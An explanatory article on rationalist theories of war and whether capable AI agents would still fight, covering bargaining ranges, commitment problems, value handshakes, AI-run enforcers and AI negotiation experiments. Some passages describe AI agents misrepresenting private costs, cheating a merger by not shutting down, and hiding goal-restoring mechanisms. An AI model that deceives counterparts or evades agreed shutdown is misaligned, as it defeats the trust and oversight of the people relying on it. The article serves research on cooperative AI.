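# Rationalist explanations of war and whether superior reasoning removes them

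## Why war between rational actors needs explaining

In political science, the bargaining theory of war explains why states fight even though both sides lose lives and money by fighting. Most wars end in some division of whatever the two sides were disputing. They could have agreed on that division beforehand and avoided the losses, so scholars who use the theory treat a war as a failed negotiation and look for why it failed. *How Is Going to War Like Buying a Car?* (Johnson 2026), an introduction for military readers, traces the idea to the economist Thomas Schelling in the 1960s. The political scientist James Fearon gave the theory its standard form in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995).

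*Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) describes an older approach that explained a war by identifying what the attacker wanted, such as land, status or an empire. That explanation was incomplete because most pairs of states never fight each other, including some that have real conflicts of interest. A motive is necessary for war, but something else also has to go wrong.

Fearon called his explanations "rationalist" because they leave out two other kinds of explanation. Leaders may be biased or muddled and ignore the costs of war, or they may see the costs clearly and not mind because soldiers and citizens bear them. Fearon thought both were important in practice, but he asked whether war could still break out without either. In the lecture notes *Causes of War*, Slantchev (2005) explains the reason for starting there. Fully rational actors are the most likely to avoid a war, so a cause that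 affects even them will not go away with goodwill or better understanding. The theory bears on advanced AI for the same reason, because better reasoning would reduce wars caused by mistakes but not necessarily wars that rational actors would also fight.

### The bargaining range

Suppose that A and B dispute a prize, such as territory, that they can divide in any proportion. A's share is x, a number from 0 to 1, and B's share is 1 − x. They can agree on some x or fight. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Fighting also does A harm worth c_A and B harm worth c_B, both greater than zero and measured in the same units as the prize.

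A's expected payoff from war is then p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − c_A, or p − c_A. B's is 1 − p − c_B. So A prefers a settlement to war if x is larger than p − c_A. B prefers it if 1 − x is larger than 1 − p − c_B, which means x is smaller than p + c_B. Both sides therefore prefer any x between p − c_A and p + c_B to war. This interval is the bargaining range. Its width is c_A + c_B, the combined cost of the war (or less, if one end falls below 0 or above 1), so there is always room for a deal as long as fighting has a cost.

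Fearon measures both cost terms relative to the value of what is at stake, so c_A depends on how much A wants the prize as well as on what A would lose in a war. A country that cares little about an island has a high cost of fighting for it even if few of its soldiers would die. A low cost in this sense is what people usually mean by resolve, a side's willingness to bear the costs of fighting for what is at stake.

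In Fearon's illustration, two players can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. Alternatively, each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each player, so neither should accept less than $30, and both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30. Each player's share can therefore fall anywhere between $30 and $70, and the $40 width of that range equals the total they would have spent on the war.

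If they fight over the $100 at a cost of $20 each, the winner ends up with $80 and the loser is down $20. If they had tossed a coin for the money instead and honoured the result, the winner would have had $100 and the loser nothing, leaving each of them $20 better off. War is inefficient because both sides would have done better to reach the same outcome without paying for a fight. This is true however lopsided the contest is and however much the winner gains.

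Raising A's chance of winning does not change this. If A's chance in the $100 game rises from 50% to 80%, the range for A's share moves from $30–$70 to $60–$100, which is just as wide. Lake and Wan conclude more generally that power affects who gets the better settlement, not how likely war is.

### What the result depends on

Fearon's proof needs three assumptions. First, p must have a single true value. The two sides may not know it and may estimate it differently, but if they are rational, they know that only one value is right and hence that some set of settlements is better than war. Second, neither side can be risk-seeking, so neither would prefer an even chance of all or nothing to half the prize for certain. Risk aversion widens the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war, and if both are risk-averse, that range exists even if war has no costs. A risk-seeking leader could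 prefer war. Fearon compares such a leader to a compulsive gambler and mentions only Hitler as a possible case. Third, the prize must be divisible, so that some available split falls within the range.

The argument also requires that the same actor decides on the war and bears its costs, that nobody enjoys fighting for its own sake, and that peace costs nothing to maintain. The last condition does not always hold, and Slantchev lists "the costs of peace" as a further cause of war. AI agents might also fail to meet some of these conditions. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, apply Fearon's theory to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human capabilities, and consider spiteful agents. An agent that values harm to its rival counts part of the damage of war as a benefit, which lowers its cost of fighting and narrows the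 bargaining range. Clifton et al. think it unlikely that any agent would find conflict entirely costless, but milder spite would still make every other cause of war more dangerous.

Two familiar explanations of war do not show why rational states fail to settle within this range. One is anarchy, meaning that no world government exists to punish an attacker. Kenneth Waltz, the theorist most associated with this explanation, wrote in 1959 that "war occurs because there is nothing to prevent it". Anarchy explains how a state is able to attack, but not why it would fight for something it could get by agreement with less loss of life and money. Fearon thinks anarchy matters for a narrower reason, which is that it makes promises between states hard to enforce.

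The other explanation, that both sides expected to gain, is inadequate because an expected gain makes war better than walking away with nothing, but not necessarily better than a settlement. In Slantchev's example, A and B dispute territory worth $10 billion. A has a 65% chance of winning, and war would cost A $2 billion and B $1 billion. A can therefore expect $6.5 billion − $2 billion = $4.5 billion from fighting, and B can expect $3.5 billion − $1 billion = $2.5 billion. These gains add up to $7 billion, which is $3 billion less than the territory is worth because the war costs that much. If A and B avoid war and share the $3 billion equally, A takes land worth $6 billion and B takes land worth $4 billion, so each gets $1.5 billion more than it could expect from fighting.

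### Three candidate causes

So there are deals that both sides would prefer to war, and something must keep them from finding one or from trusting it once they have. Fearon is confident in two explanations and has doubts about a third.

Private information is what one side knows about its own strength or resolve that the other does not. It can hide the bargaining range completely. If each player in the $100 game feels certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 gives both of them that much. Uncertainty about resolve can also lead to war. A side that does not know how much its rival will tolerate may rationally make a large demand and accept some chance of war, because it gains so much if the rival gives in. But ignorance alone is a poor explanation, since the side with the secret could reveal it and spare both a war. An incentive to misrepresent prevents this, because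 a side can get better terms or keep a military advantage by bluffing about its private information or concealing it. Johnson gives an example of each. In the 1950s Nikita Khrushchev cut Soviet defence spending while boasting of bombers and missiles produced at a feverish pace, and Nazi Germany hid its preparations for the invasions of 1939 and 1940 behind ordinary diplomacy. Since a weak state would also claim to be strong, a strong state's claim is little evidence of its strength. Game theorists use the term cheap talk for statements that a speaker loses nothing by making, whether true or false.

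A commitment problem can cause war even between sides that have no secrets from each other. Both prefer some settlement to war, but it fails because one side would later gain by breaking it and the other knows this. Johnson compares bargaining between states to haggling over a used car, but he says the comparison fails here because a court will enforce a signed sales contract and states have no court with equivalent power. Germany accepted the Treaty of Versailles when it was weak in 1919, then repudiated it in the 1930s once it was strong. Commitment problems cause two kinds of war. In a preventive war, a side attacks because it expects to be weaker later and does not trust the terms it will get then. In a preemptive war, a side attacks because striking first improves its odds of winning, which gives each side reason to break the peace before the other does.

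The doubtful explanation is indivisible stakes, where the sides cannot divide the disputed good. Only one prince could sit on the throne of Spain, and a dispute over the choice led to the Franco-Prussian War. If one side must get everything and the other nothing, both possible outcomes may lie outside the bargaining range. Fearon accepts this logic but doubts that it explains many wars. States can pay each other, trade one issue against another, take turns or draw lots. He suspects that domestic politics is usually the obstacle when they do none of these. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) treats indivisibility as another commitment problem, which would leave two causes instead of three.

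### What "superior reasoning" can mean

Lake and Wan regard doubts about whether leaders are rational as the main challenge to the theory. Those doubts may be less serious when the actors are AI systems, or when leaders have such systems to correct them. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, report that groups of AI agents already trade million-dollar assets and recommend actions to commanders in battle. They define conflict as any outcome, between parties with partly opposed interests, that could have been better for one party without being worse for another. That covers lawsuits and overfished lakes as well as wars, and it makes firms as relevant as states. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, and McCauley (2026), in *Promise or Peril?*, discuss human leaders who use AI when they decide whether to go to war. *Will AI and Humanity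 Go to War?* considers a war between an AI system and humanity. The difference matters because a rival could in principle copy and examine an AI agent, which is software, but not a cabinet that takes advice from one.

"Superior reasoning" is also too vague. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) treats understanding, communication and commitment as distinct capabilities that cooperation may depend on, along with supporting institutions. An actor could be far better than any human at one of these capabilities and no better at the others. People who talk about superhuman AI often also mean power or speed, which are different from all three.

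One part of superior reasoning is the ability to draw better conclusions from the same evidence. Two military staffs may study identical data on a new weapon and still disagree about how a war would go, because the problem is hard. Fearon attributes such disagreements to bounded rationality, the limits on anyone's ability to work things out, and a better reasoner should have fewer of them. But better reasoning does not reveal what the other side is hiding, and thinking further ahead can sometimes do harm. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual cheating. If they play a fixed number of rounds, players who reason all the way through see no point in cooperating in the last round, so they see none in the round before it, and so on back to the first, and they cheat from the start. *Open Problems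 in Cooperative AI* notes that this chain of reasoning cannot fully undo cooperation between players whose knowledge of each other's knowledge runs out before the chain is complete.

Proving facts about oneself to others takes a different ability, which a very intelligent agent may lack. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that failures of information are especially likely between humans and AI, partly because AI systems are so hard to interpret. Clifton and his co-authors imagine that AI agents with something to hide could get round this by copying themselves. The copies would inspect one another and send back only what the originals need to strike a bargain. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton develop the underlying idea of conditional disclosure, in which an agent reveals private information only if the other side has bound itself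 not to misuse it. This requires both the ability to prove facts and the ability to make binding promises.

Solving a commitment problem requires players to bind their future conduct. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player that can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other player cooperates removes the other's reason to cheat. This is a conditional commitment, a binding policy whose action depends on what the other side does or has bound itself to do. AI agents may be able to make such commitments in ways that no government can. Clifton and his co-authors suggest that two AI agents could build a successor system whose goal is to carry out their treaty. But the ability to make binding commitments can also cause conflict. If both players in the $100 game bind themselves in advance to take no less than $60, they will fight, even if by then they know everything about each other.

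Greater power or speed changes the numbers in the model, and may not make peace more likely. If new technology cuts the cost of fighting in the $100 game from $20 to $5 for each side, the range of acceptable deals shrinks from $30–$70 to $45–$55. A deal is still possible, but a much smaller misjudgement is enough to miss it. Greater speed may also make a settlement based on today's odds out of date before anyone has carried it out. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's two main causes to states racing to build superintelligence, and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any of them succeeds, mostly because of commitment problems.

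These abilities may not arrive together. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes good bargaining as "a distinct skill" that does not come automatically with intelligence. Clifton and his co-authors worry that early AGIs might be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can inspect a rival's workings or build a successor that keeps a treaty. Until then, they may be little better than humans at avoiding war.

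## The view that sufficiently capable agents would not fight

Some writers think that later AI systems, if sufficiently capable, would never fight each other. Vladimir Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, argued for this view in the comments on his post of 26 June 2017, *Self-modification as a game theory problem*. He was replying to a commenter who had suggested that any two sufficiently advanced agents would go to war, because each could fake the evidence of its goals and so neither could trust the other. Slepnev wrote that war wastes resources and happens only when two agents have different beliefs about who would win, which means that at least one of them is wrong. Sufficiently rational agents, he argued, would agree on the odds and "trade resources in that proportion".

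Dividing the prize in proportion to each side's chance of winning always falls within the bargaining range, because war would destroy part of the prize. If A has a 70% chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the prize, A gets 70% of the prize by settling, compared with an expected 56% (0.7 × 0.8) by fighting, and B gets 30% instead of an expected 24%.

The full argument has five premises, which call for different abilities:

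1. War destroys something that both sides value, so some settlements are better for both than fighting. This is the bargaining range, and it requires no special ability.
2. Agents with the same evidence will agree on each side's chance of winning and on what a war would cost. This requires better inference.
3. Each agent can show the other any relevant evidence that it alone has. This requires proof of private facts.
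4. The agents can settle on one of the many deals in the range. Better inference may help here, but Slepnev himself calls bargaining between AIs "a very hard problem".
5. Each agent will keep to the deal even if it could later gain by breaking it. This requires binding promises.

The original comment mentions only waste and agreement about the odds. Slepnev defended the rest in his replies.

One challenge was that agents with identical evidence can still disagree if they started from different prior beliefs, the probabilities they held before seeing any evidence. Slepnev answered that one can redescribe a difference in beliefs as a difference in values, and agents that value things differently can trade. For example, an agent that gives a coin a 90% chance of landing heads makes the same choices as one that gives it 50% but cares nine times as much about what happens if it lands heads.

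This alone does not produce a peaceful split. If A and B each put their own chance of winning at 80%, there may still be no division that both prefer to war. But they could bet on the outcome if they had a less destructive way to find out who would win. Slepnev suggests a simulated war, or a real one confined to 1% of the universe, with both sides bound in advance to accept the result. Each would expect about 80% of the prize from the bet, so both would prefer it to war. However, this works only if the loser can be relied on to accept the result.

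### The objection from Fearon

A reader of Fearon objected in the same thread that Slepnev had left out commitment problems. The reader thought Slepnev might be right about superintelligences, since it is unclear whether superintelligence brings the ability to make commitments, but worried more about private information and the incentive to misrepresent it. Two agents that know so little about each other that they would fight rather than bargain might also fight rather than bind themselves to exchange information and then bargain. A superintelligence also does not have to be a single agent. In a state, the people who choose war can take most of the gains and leave most of the losses to others, and the reader expected that something similar could happen inside an AI system.

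For hidden strength, Slepnev proposed conditional disclosure, in which B binds itself to give A a larger share if A's secret advantage proves real. On commitment, he said that by "sufficiently rational" he meant something close to a mathematical ideal, and that such agents "should be able to precommit". He believed that superintelligences would find a way to achieve their mutual interest even if people could not think of one.

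This reply makes the conclusion partly a matter of definition. If an agent must be able to bind itself to count as sufficiently rational, then commitment problems cannot cause war between sufficiently rational agents. But a superhuman reasoner might not meet that definition. The optimistic view therefore depends on what means of commitment capable AI systems would have, and its proponents have suggested several.

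### Building a joint successor

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared cooperation between two AIs to cooperation between two companies. Companies can trade, which means paying to negotiate and enforce contracts. Or they can merge, which avoids some of those costs but makes it harder to keep the people who run the larger company working for its owners. Two AIs could merge without that drawback by building a third AI to pursue a weighted average of their goals, then transferring all their information and assets to it. Each would need to check the new AI only once, during construction, which Dai thought much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running. Unlike a treaty, a completed merger also deals with the commitment problem, because there is no longer a separate side that could grow stronger and demand new terms.

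LessWrong's entry on *values handshakes* uses the term for such a deal between superintelligences. In its example, taken from Scott Alexander's essay *The Hour I First Believed*, humans build an AI to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda Galaxy build one to turn it into thumbtacks. If the two fought when they met, either might be wiped out, both would spend resources on weapons instead of paperclips or thumbtacks, and the winner might be too weak to resist a third party.

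The AIs would have to specify the successor's goal carefully. Suppose they agree that the paperclip AI would win a war with 60% probability, so they give paperclips a weight of 0.6 and thumbtacks a weight of 0.4. If r is the share of all matter that becomes paperclips, and matter makes either product equally well, the successor maximises 0.6r + 0.4(1 − r), or 0.4 + 0.2r. This is largest when r = 1, so the successor would make only paperclips, and the thumbtack AI would have done better to fight. The AIs could avoid this by writing a 60–40 split of matter into the successor's goal. They could also draw lots, with a 60% chance that the successor makes only paperclips and a 40% chance that it makes only thumbtacks, which would give each AI the same odds as a war without the losses.

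In Slepnev's version of the procedure, the AIs bargain over a design, build the successor in a place both can monitor, transfer their resources to it gradually and then shut down. He thought they could arrange the process so that any deviation would help the other side. A commenter replied that one AI might cheat at the end by staying on when the other shuts down. An AI that had handed over everything would have little left to cheat with, but the other would have to be sure it had kept nothing back.

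The terms of a merger also depend on what each side could do in a war. Slepnev said that if the paperclip AI had a button that could destroy half of what the other AI valued, their merged successor would give more priority to paperclips. He saw this as a reason not to expect an arms race, because the bargain would already account for the predicted losses from one. But it also means that agents get better terms if they can do harm, and that a party with almost no chance of winning a war can expect almost nothing. In SayIt's *2025 10 20 conversation with plex* (2025), one speaker says the superintelligent Minds of Iain M. Banks's Culture novels have something like a value handshake, so that if one did something repulsive, the others would unite to stop it. The same speaker expects that in reality humans would end up as irrelevant as the more powerful agents found convenient. Peace among AI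 systems might not be good for anyone too weak to be included in the deal.

### Changing one's own goals

Dai also considered minds that cannot merge but can modify themselves. A group of them could all adopt the same combined goal, perhaps with a trusted third party to check that everyone had done so. He noted that this might stop working once only two groups were left, because no third party would remain.

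A single agent can also use this method to make a promise believable. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a game in which an AGI promises a person called Alice a reward if she chooses to be nice rather than mean. For example, suppose the AGI gains 10 if Alice is nice and loses 4 if it gives her the reward. Once Alice has been nice, the AGI does better to keep the reward. She can foresee this, so she is mean and the AGI gets nothing. Now suppose that before she chooses, the AGI visibly changes its goals so that it would lose 5 by breaking its word. It will then prefer to give the reward, so Alice can rely on the promise and be nice. The AGI ends up with 10 − 4 = 6, which is better by its original goals than the nothing it would have got without changing them.

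Miller and colleagues argue that an agent would change its own goals under three conditions: it expects the change to serve its old goals better, it cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly observe its goals. An AGI that quickly became the most powerful agent in the world would probably not care how others treated it, so this method is least likely to restrain the agents that others have most reason to fear. Even a sincere change might be hard to trust. In the story that opens their paper, an AGI searches itself for a hidden mechanism, planted by its earlier self, that would restore its old goals.

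An agent can also make its threats believable by changing its goals. Miller and colleagues quote the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008), who suggested that an agent might give itself a desire for revenge, even revenge that would leave it worse off, and reveal this desire to deter attackers. If deterrence then failed, the agent would want to retaliate, so the change could make a war harder to stop even though it had made one less likely to start.

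Human leaders cannot yet rewrite their preferences in this way. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, the philosopher Will MacAskill (2025) expects that people will probably gain this ability. His examples are a religious zealot and an ideological extremist who make their convictions permanent. A head of government could presumably use the same technology to become permanently unwilling to break a treaty, but also to rule out ever compromising.

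### Institutions run by AI

Parties that want to stay separate and keep their own goals could build an enforcer instead. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AGI would make it feasible to set up institutions that faithfully pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. States with conflicting values could design AI systems to carry out a compromise, then give those systems enough military power to enforce it. The paper suggests that the ability to build AI systems with any chosen goal "could provide a solution to commitment problems".

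Human institutions drift because officials have their own aims and each generation reinterprets what the last one wrote. Finnveden and his co-authors think an AI-run institution could avoid both problems. It could store complete AI minds that understood the original agreement, keep copies in many places, and use error correction to prevent the data from degrading. In an unforeseen case, it could start a fresh copy of the original mind and ask for a ruling. To guard against a bad briefing, it could brief several copies in different ways and have them discuss the case. MacAskill compares this to having the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton interpret the US Constitution instead of the Supreme Court. Enforcement might also be affordable. Finnveden and his co-authors estimated that renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses cost about $10 an hour in 2022, and they expected the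 price to fall.

Finnveden and his co-authors argue that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone is likely to build one. They assume that people will have learned how to give AI systems the goals they intend, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. They also assume that the institution has uncontested military and economic dominance, which it could get if a large majority of the world's powers agreed to create and arm it. They regard reaching that agreement as a much bigger obstacle than paying for the institution. Until the enforcer exists, the states negotiating over it have no one to enforce their promises, and a state that expects to be stronger in a few years has reason to delay. Two rival enforcers would have the same problem with each other that two states have now.

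*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* describes a less drastic arrangement, an arbitrator that would check whether AI systems intended to keep their promises but would not punish those that broke them. Several systems of similar ability would build it together so that none could secretly bias it. To detect their deceptions, the arbitrator would have to stay far more capable than any of them, so they would have to keep supplying resources for its growth. That would be worthwhile only if the deals it made possible were worth more than those resources. The post also warns that AI systems built by current methods may be as hard to interpret as human brains, which would make their commitments hard to believe.

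### Making bargaining cheap

More recent proposals concern AI agents that negotiate on behalf of people and firms. They build on the work of the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their dispute privately if bargaining were cheap and easy. In practice, finding everyone affected, negotiating with them and enforcing the result often costs too much. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, writes that AI is "collapsing" these costs. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, likewise predicts that AI agents will reduce them dramatically in digital markets.

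Seb Krier goes furthest in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, imagines that everyone has an AI agent that knows their preferences and can negotiate with millions of others. If a child has asthma, the family's agent could charge diesel lorries a fee to drive down their street, and a lorry's agent would work out at once whether to pay or take another route. Ten thousand residents could form a coalition against a polluting factory almost instantly. Negotiations that now cost $10,000 in legal fees might cost pennies. Krier expects people to start with things like office thermostats and shared chores, and thinks the same methods might "perhaps one day" help with disputes between states.

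He also proposes a way to discourage people from exaggerating their demands. If a developer wants to build in a neighbourhood, each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software combines the answers into a single offer. Homeowners who overstate their price risk losing the deal, and they gain nothing from overstating if it goes through, because everyone receives the same payment. Two states dividing a territory would still have an incentive to misrepresent how much they were willing to fight for, because each state's claim could directly affect its own share.

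Cheaper bargaining should help most where the stakes are small or the parties are numerous, because negotiating can then cost more than a deal is worth. The cost of negotiating rarely stops two governments from avoiding a war, since diplomacy costs almost nothing compared with fighting. Krier also relies on a state to enforce AI agents' contracts, so that a lorry company that refuses to pay its fee can be taken to court. He concedes that no such authority exists above a sovereign, which "can always renege". He proposes public records and automated audits, which would make breaking an agreement more politically damaging but would not stop a government that was willing to accept the damage.

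## The view that better reasoning leaves the causes of war in place

The main reply to this optimism is that the actors in the bargaining model already reason perfectly and still fight. Better reasoning can therefore prevent only wars caused by bad reasoning. The strength of this reply depends on how many wars bad reasoning causes, and on whether "better reasoning" also includes the ability to prove facts and keep promises.

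### Same evidence, same odds

Fearon gives three reasons why two sides might disagree about who would win a war. Their leaders may be biased, for instance by nationalist talk about the courage of their soldiers. Their analysts may draw different conclusions from the same facts because war is complicated. Or one side may know something that the other does not.

Fearon holds that fully rational leaders can disagree about the likely outcome of a war only if they have different information. He relies on the economist John Harsanyi, who argued in 1968 that two rational agents with the same information about an uncertain event should have the same beliefs about it. Fearon therefore attributes disagreements that come only from complexity to bounded rationality.

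If A's military staff puts A's chance of winning at 70% and B's staff puts it at 40% from the same data, at least one has made a mistake that a better reasoner would avoid. But if A's estimate is higher because A has a secret weapon, B's staff could reason flawlessly and still underestimate A's chance of winning.

Robert Aumann proved a related result in 1976. Suppose two rational people start from the same prior beliefs and then see different evidence. If their current estimates are common knowledge, meaning that each knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on, the estimates must be equal, because each person treats the other's estimate as evidence and adjusts. This suggests that rational enemies could agree on the odds of winning by exchanging honest estimates, without revealing any secrets. But a side that gains by appearing strong has reason to overstate its chances,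 and the other side knows this. That incentive prevents the exchange from working, however well both sides reason.

### Can two optimists rationally fight?

Actions may be more informative than announcements. Fey and Ramsay illustrate this with a dice game in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007). Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each pays a small fee. A naive player would agree with a 4, 5 or 6. But if Bob plays only with 4 or more, a 4 can at best tie, so Alice should not play with one. Bob can work this out too, which leaves only 5s and 6s. Now a 5 can at best tie, so both drop it. Two 6s always tie, and a tie is not worth the fee, so they never play.

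Fey and Ramsay prove that the same reasoning rules out a war in which both sides fight because each expects to do better by fighting. They assume that the sides have the same priors, that war requires both to stand firm, and that either can choose a settlement instead. If my enemy is also willing to fight, I should suspect that I have overestimated my chances. The result holds even for some leaders who ignore bad news, provided they never rule out the truth and their lapses follow a certain pattern. Preventing this kind of war therefore doesn't require perfect reasoning, and superhuman reasoning may add little.

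In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), Slantchev and Tarar object that a state cannot impose peace on an opponent that prefers to fight. In their model, one side makes a final offer without knowing how strong the other is. Suppose the prize is $100 and fighting costs $20, as before, and B is either strong and has a 70% chance of winning, or weak and has a 30% chance. A strong B expects $70 − $20 = $50 from war, and a weak B expects $30 − $20 = $10.

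If A offers B $50, B accepts whether it is weak or strong, and A keeps $50. If A offers $10, a weak B accepts and A keeps $90, but a strong B fights, and A can expect $30 − $20 = $10. If A thinks there is a 25% chance that B is strong, the low offer is worth 0.75 × $90 + 0.25 × $10 = $70 to A. That is more than $50, so A makes the low offer and takes a 25% risk of war. A has made no mistake, and a more intelligent A with the same information would do the same. Fearon gets a similar result when A doesn't know B's costs, rather than its strength.

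Fey and Ramsay had already answered that this kind of war depends on A being unable to make another offer. Once B refuses $10, A knows that B is strong, so A would rather settle than fight. However, if B expected a refusal to bring a better offer, a weak B would also have reason to refuse, and A would learn less from a refusal. In a later paper, *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War* (2016), Fey and Ramsay modelled the bargaining itself and concluded that mutual optimism is at best a partial explanation for war. The dispute is mostly about what counts as mutual optimism. Neither side denies that private information can lead rational states to war.

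### How many wars come from bad reasoning?

The war between Russia and Japan in 1904 shows how hard it can be to separate error from secrecy. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Fearon attributes much of this disagreement to private information, since Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. The Russians would not have believed Japan if it had told them this, and revealing its plans would have made the plans less likely to work. A better analyst in St Petersburg might have questioned the common European view that Japan was weak, but would still not have known those plans.

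Fearon suspected that bounded rationality might cause more disagreements about relative power than private information about military capabilities does. If such information often mattered, rational leaders would lower their estimate of their own chances of winning when an opponent refused to back down. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders had done this, although they often changed their minds about an opponent's resolve.

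This concession supports the optimists. Leaders may not have revised their odds because the other side had no important secrets, in which case bias or complexity caused the disagreement. Or there may have been secrets, and the leaders missed the kind of inference that Alice and Bob make. Better reasoning would help in both cases. But it would not reveal an opponent's resolve, and two states that agree exactly on the odds can still fight a preventive war.

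Scholars also disagree about how much error contributed to particular wars. In *What Caused the Iraq War?*, a reply to the political scientist David Lake, Debs and Monteiro argue that one can explain the war without assuming that anyone acted irrationally. They do not claim that their explanation is complete.

Experiments with AI systems have found both mistakes and misrepresentation. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 bargained with varying amounts of information about each other. Sonnet knew its own value or cost, but in 13 of 270 negotiations it tried to accept a deal that would have left it worse off. Eight of these attempts came when the agents had the least information, and none came when they had full information. A better reasoner should not make this mistake. In another negotiation, an agent made a false claim about its private costs. That may have been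 good strategy, and a more capable agent might do it more convincingly.

### A list of the causes

Clifton and his co-authors have made the most systematic case that capable AI systems could still fight. They define costly conflict as an outcome that is worse for everyone involved than some other outcome. They define a rational agent as one that maximises its subjective expected utility, the average value of an action's possible results, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. They argue that there are only six ways such agents can end up in costly conflict.

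| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Private information that an agent cannot or will not disclose | A attacks because it thinks B will probably give in, but B is determined to fight |
| Inability to commit to cooperation | Two players cheat each other in a prisoner's dilemma |
| Indivisible stakes, with no way to draw lots | Two countries fight over a holy site |
| A bad equilibrium when a better one exists | Two hunters each chase a hare because each expects the other to, though together they could catch a stag |
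| Miscoordination | Two drivers head straight for each other, each expecting the other to swerve |
| Fear that the other side punishes cooperation | An agent refuses ever to cooperate because its rival might penalise agents that offer to |

The first four can occur in equilibrium, where each agent's policy is the best response to the other's. The last two occur when agents are wrong or unsure about each other's policies. Clifton and his co-authors think agents are unlikely to settle on a bad equilibrium or to refuse to cooperate for fear of punishment.

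The argument for completeness works by elimination, starting with agents that have no secrets. Kalai and colleagues showed in 2010 that if such agents can make conditional commitments and draw lots together, any outcome that wastes nothing and gives each agent more than it could guarantee itself alone can occur in equilibrium. So if every equilibrium is wasteful, the agents must be unable to commit or to draw lots.

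Private information can also make conflict rational, as with A's low offer, but only if the agents cannot or will not disclose it. If none of these obstacles is present, there is an equilibrium that avoids conflict. Agents can fail to reach it only if they settle on a worse equilibrium or fail to predict each other's policies. In the second case, either they all try to cooperate and fail, or at least one of them does not try.

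Miscoordination is the main addition to Fearon's list. Fearon assumed that rational states would find a good equilibrium if one existed, and thought it far-fetched that two states would fail to do so if coordination were their only problem. Clifton and his co-authors assume only that each agent does what seems best given its own beliefs, which may be wrong. In their central example, two agents each bind themselves to demands the other will not meet.

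### Is the list complete?

Better reasoning might not prevent war between agents with different priors. The results of Harsanyi and Aumann require agents to start from the same beliefs, but an agent can maximise its subjective expected utility whatever beliefs it starts from. Suppose two AI systems have disclosed everything to each other and can make binding promises, but each still puts its own chance of winning at 80% because their developers gave them different priors. If war costs each side a tenth of the prize, each expects 70% of the prize from fighting. No division of the prize gives both of them that much, and neither does a lottery if they agree on its odds.

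The two systems could bet on a simulated war, as Slepnev suggested, but only if both trusted the simulation. Otherwise they may fight, even though neither has a secret, breaks a promise or misjudges the other's policy. Both will then be worse off than if they had reached the same result without fighting. Fey and Ramsay prove that having different priors is formally equivalent to sharing priors but processing information incorrectly. One could therefore call this a failure of reasoning, but that would not show which system should change its mind.

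Clifton and his co-authors are also inconsistent about indivisible stakes. They include such stakes in the full list, but argue in a footnote that when rational agents fight over an indivisible good, the conflict is not inefficient for them. Whether it is inefficient depends on whether a lottery the agents cannot hold counts as a better outcome.

A more practical limitation is that the list treats each side as a single agent. Like Fearon's theory, it therefore leaves out wars in which leaders gain and others suffer the losses. This omission matters for states and firms that use AI, because if a leader stands to gain from a war that will ruin the country, an excellent AI adviser that serves the leader may make the war more likely.

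### Why capable AI systems might still fight

Clifton and his co-authors think AGIs may be much better than people at disclosing information and making commitments, but they give three reasons why this might not be enough to prevent war.

One reason the causes of war might remain is competitive pressure early on. AI systems that cannot understand each other's workings might still be able to design successors that are easier to inspect. But if this is slow and difficult, a system that attempts it may fall dangerously far behind its rivals. All of them might then stay opaque, even if they would all prefer to be transparent. Another reason is that the power to start a destructive conflict may arrive before the ability to prove facts or make binding promises.

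The last reason is that there may be limits to what any computer can work out. An advanced AI civilisation's willingness to fight might depend on too many things to summarise. To discover it, others might have to run simulations of its behaviour in different situations that take a lot of computation, and they might still be unable to verify that it had disclosed the truth. The first two problems might be temporary, though war could break out before they were solved. Computational limits might persist, because agents that get better at simulating others may also become harder to simulate.

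*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a kind of private information that may be particularly hard to disclose. State A is about to gain a decisive advantage from powerful AI, and state B may attack first because it fears losing its sovereignty. Only A knows whether it would prefer to violate B's sovereignty once it could, and B could know everything about A's weapons without knowing this.

Hammond and colleagues distinguish failures that greater capability should reduce from failures that it may not. Agents with the same goal should coordinate better as they get better at communicating and predicting each other. But agents with different goals face the same choice as A in the $100 game, between asking for more and reducing the risk of refusal. Hammond and colleagues attribute these bargaining failures to incentives rather than a lack of ability, so they think general advances in AI may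 not solve them by default. They cite a 1983 theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, which shows that if a buyer and a seller each keep private how much they value a good, bargaining cannot in general guarantee that they trade whenever a trade would benefit both.

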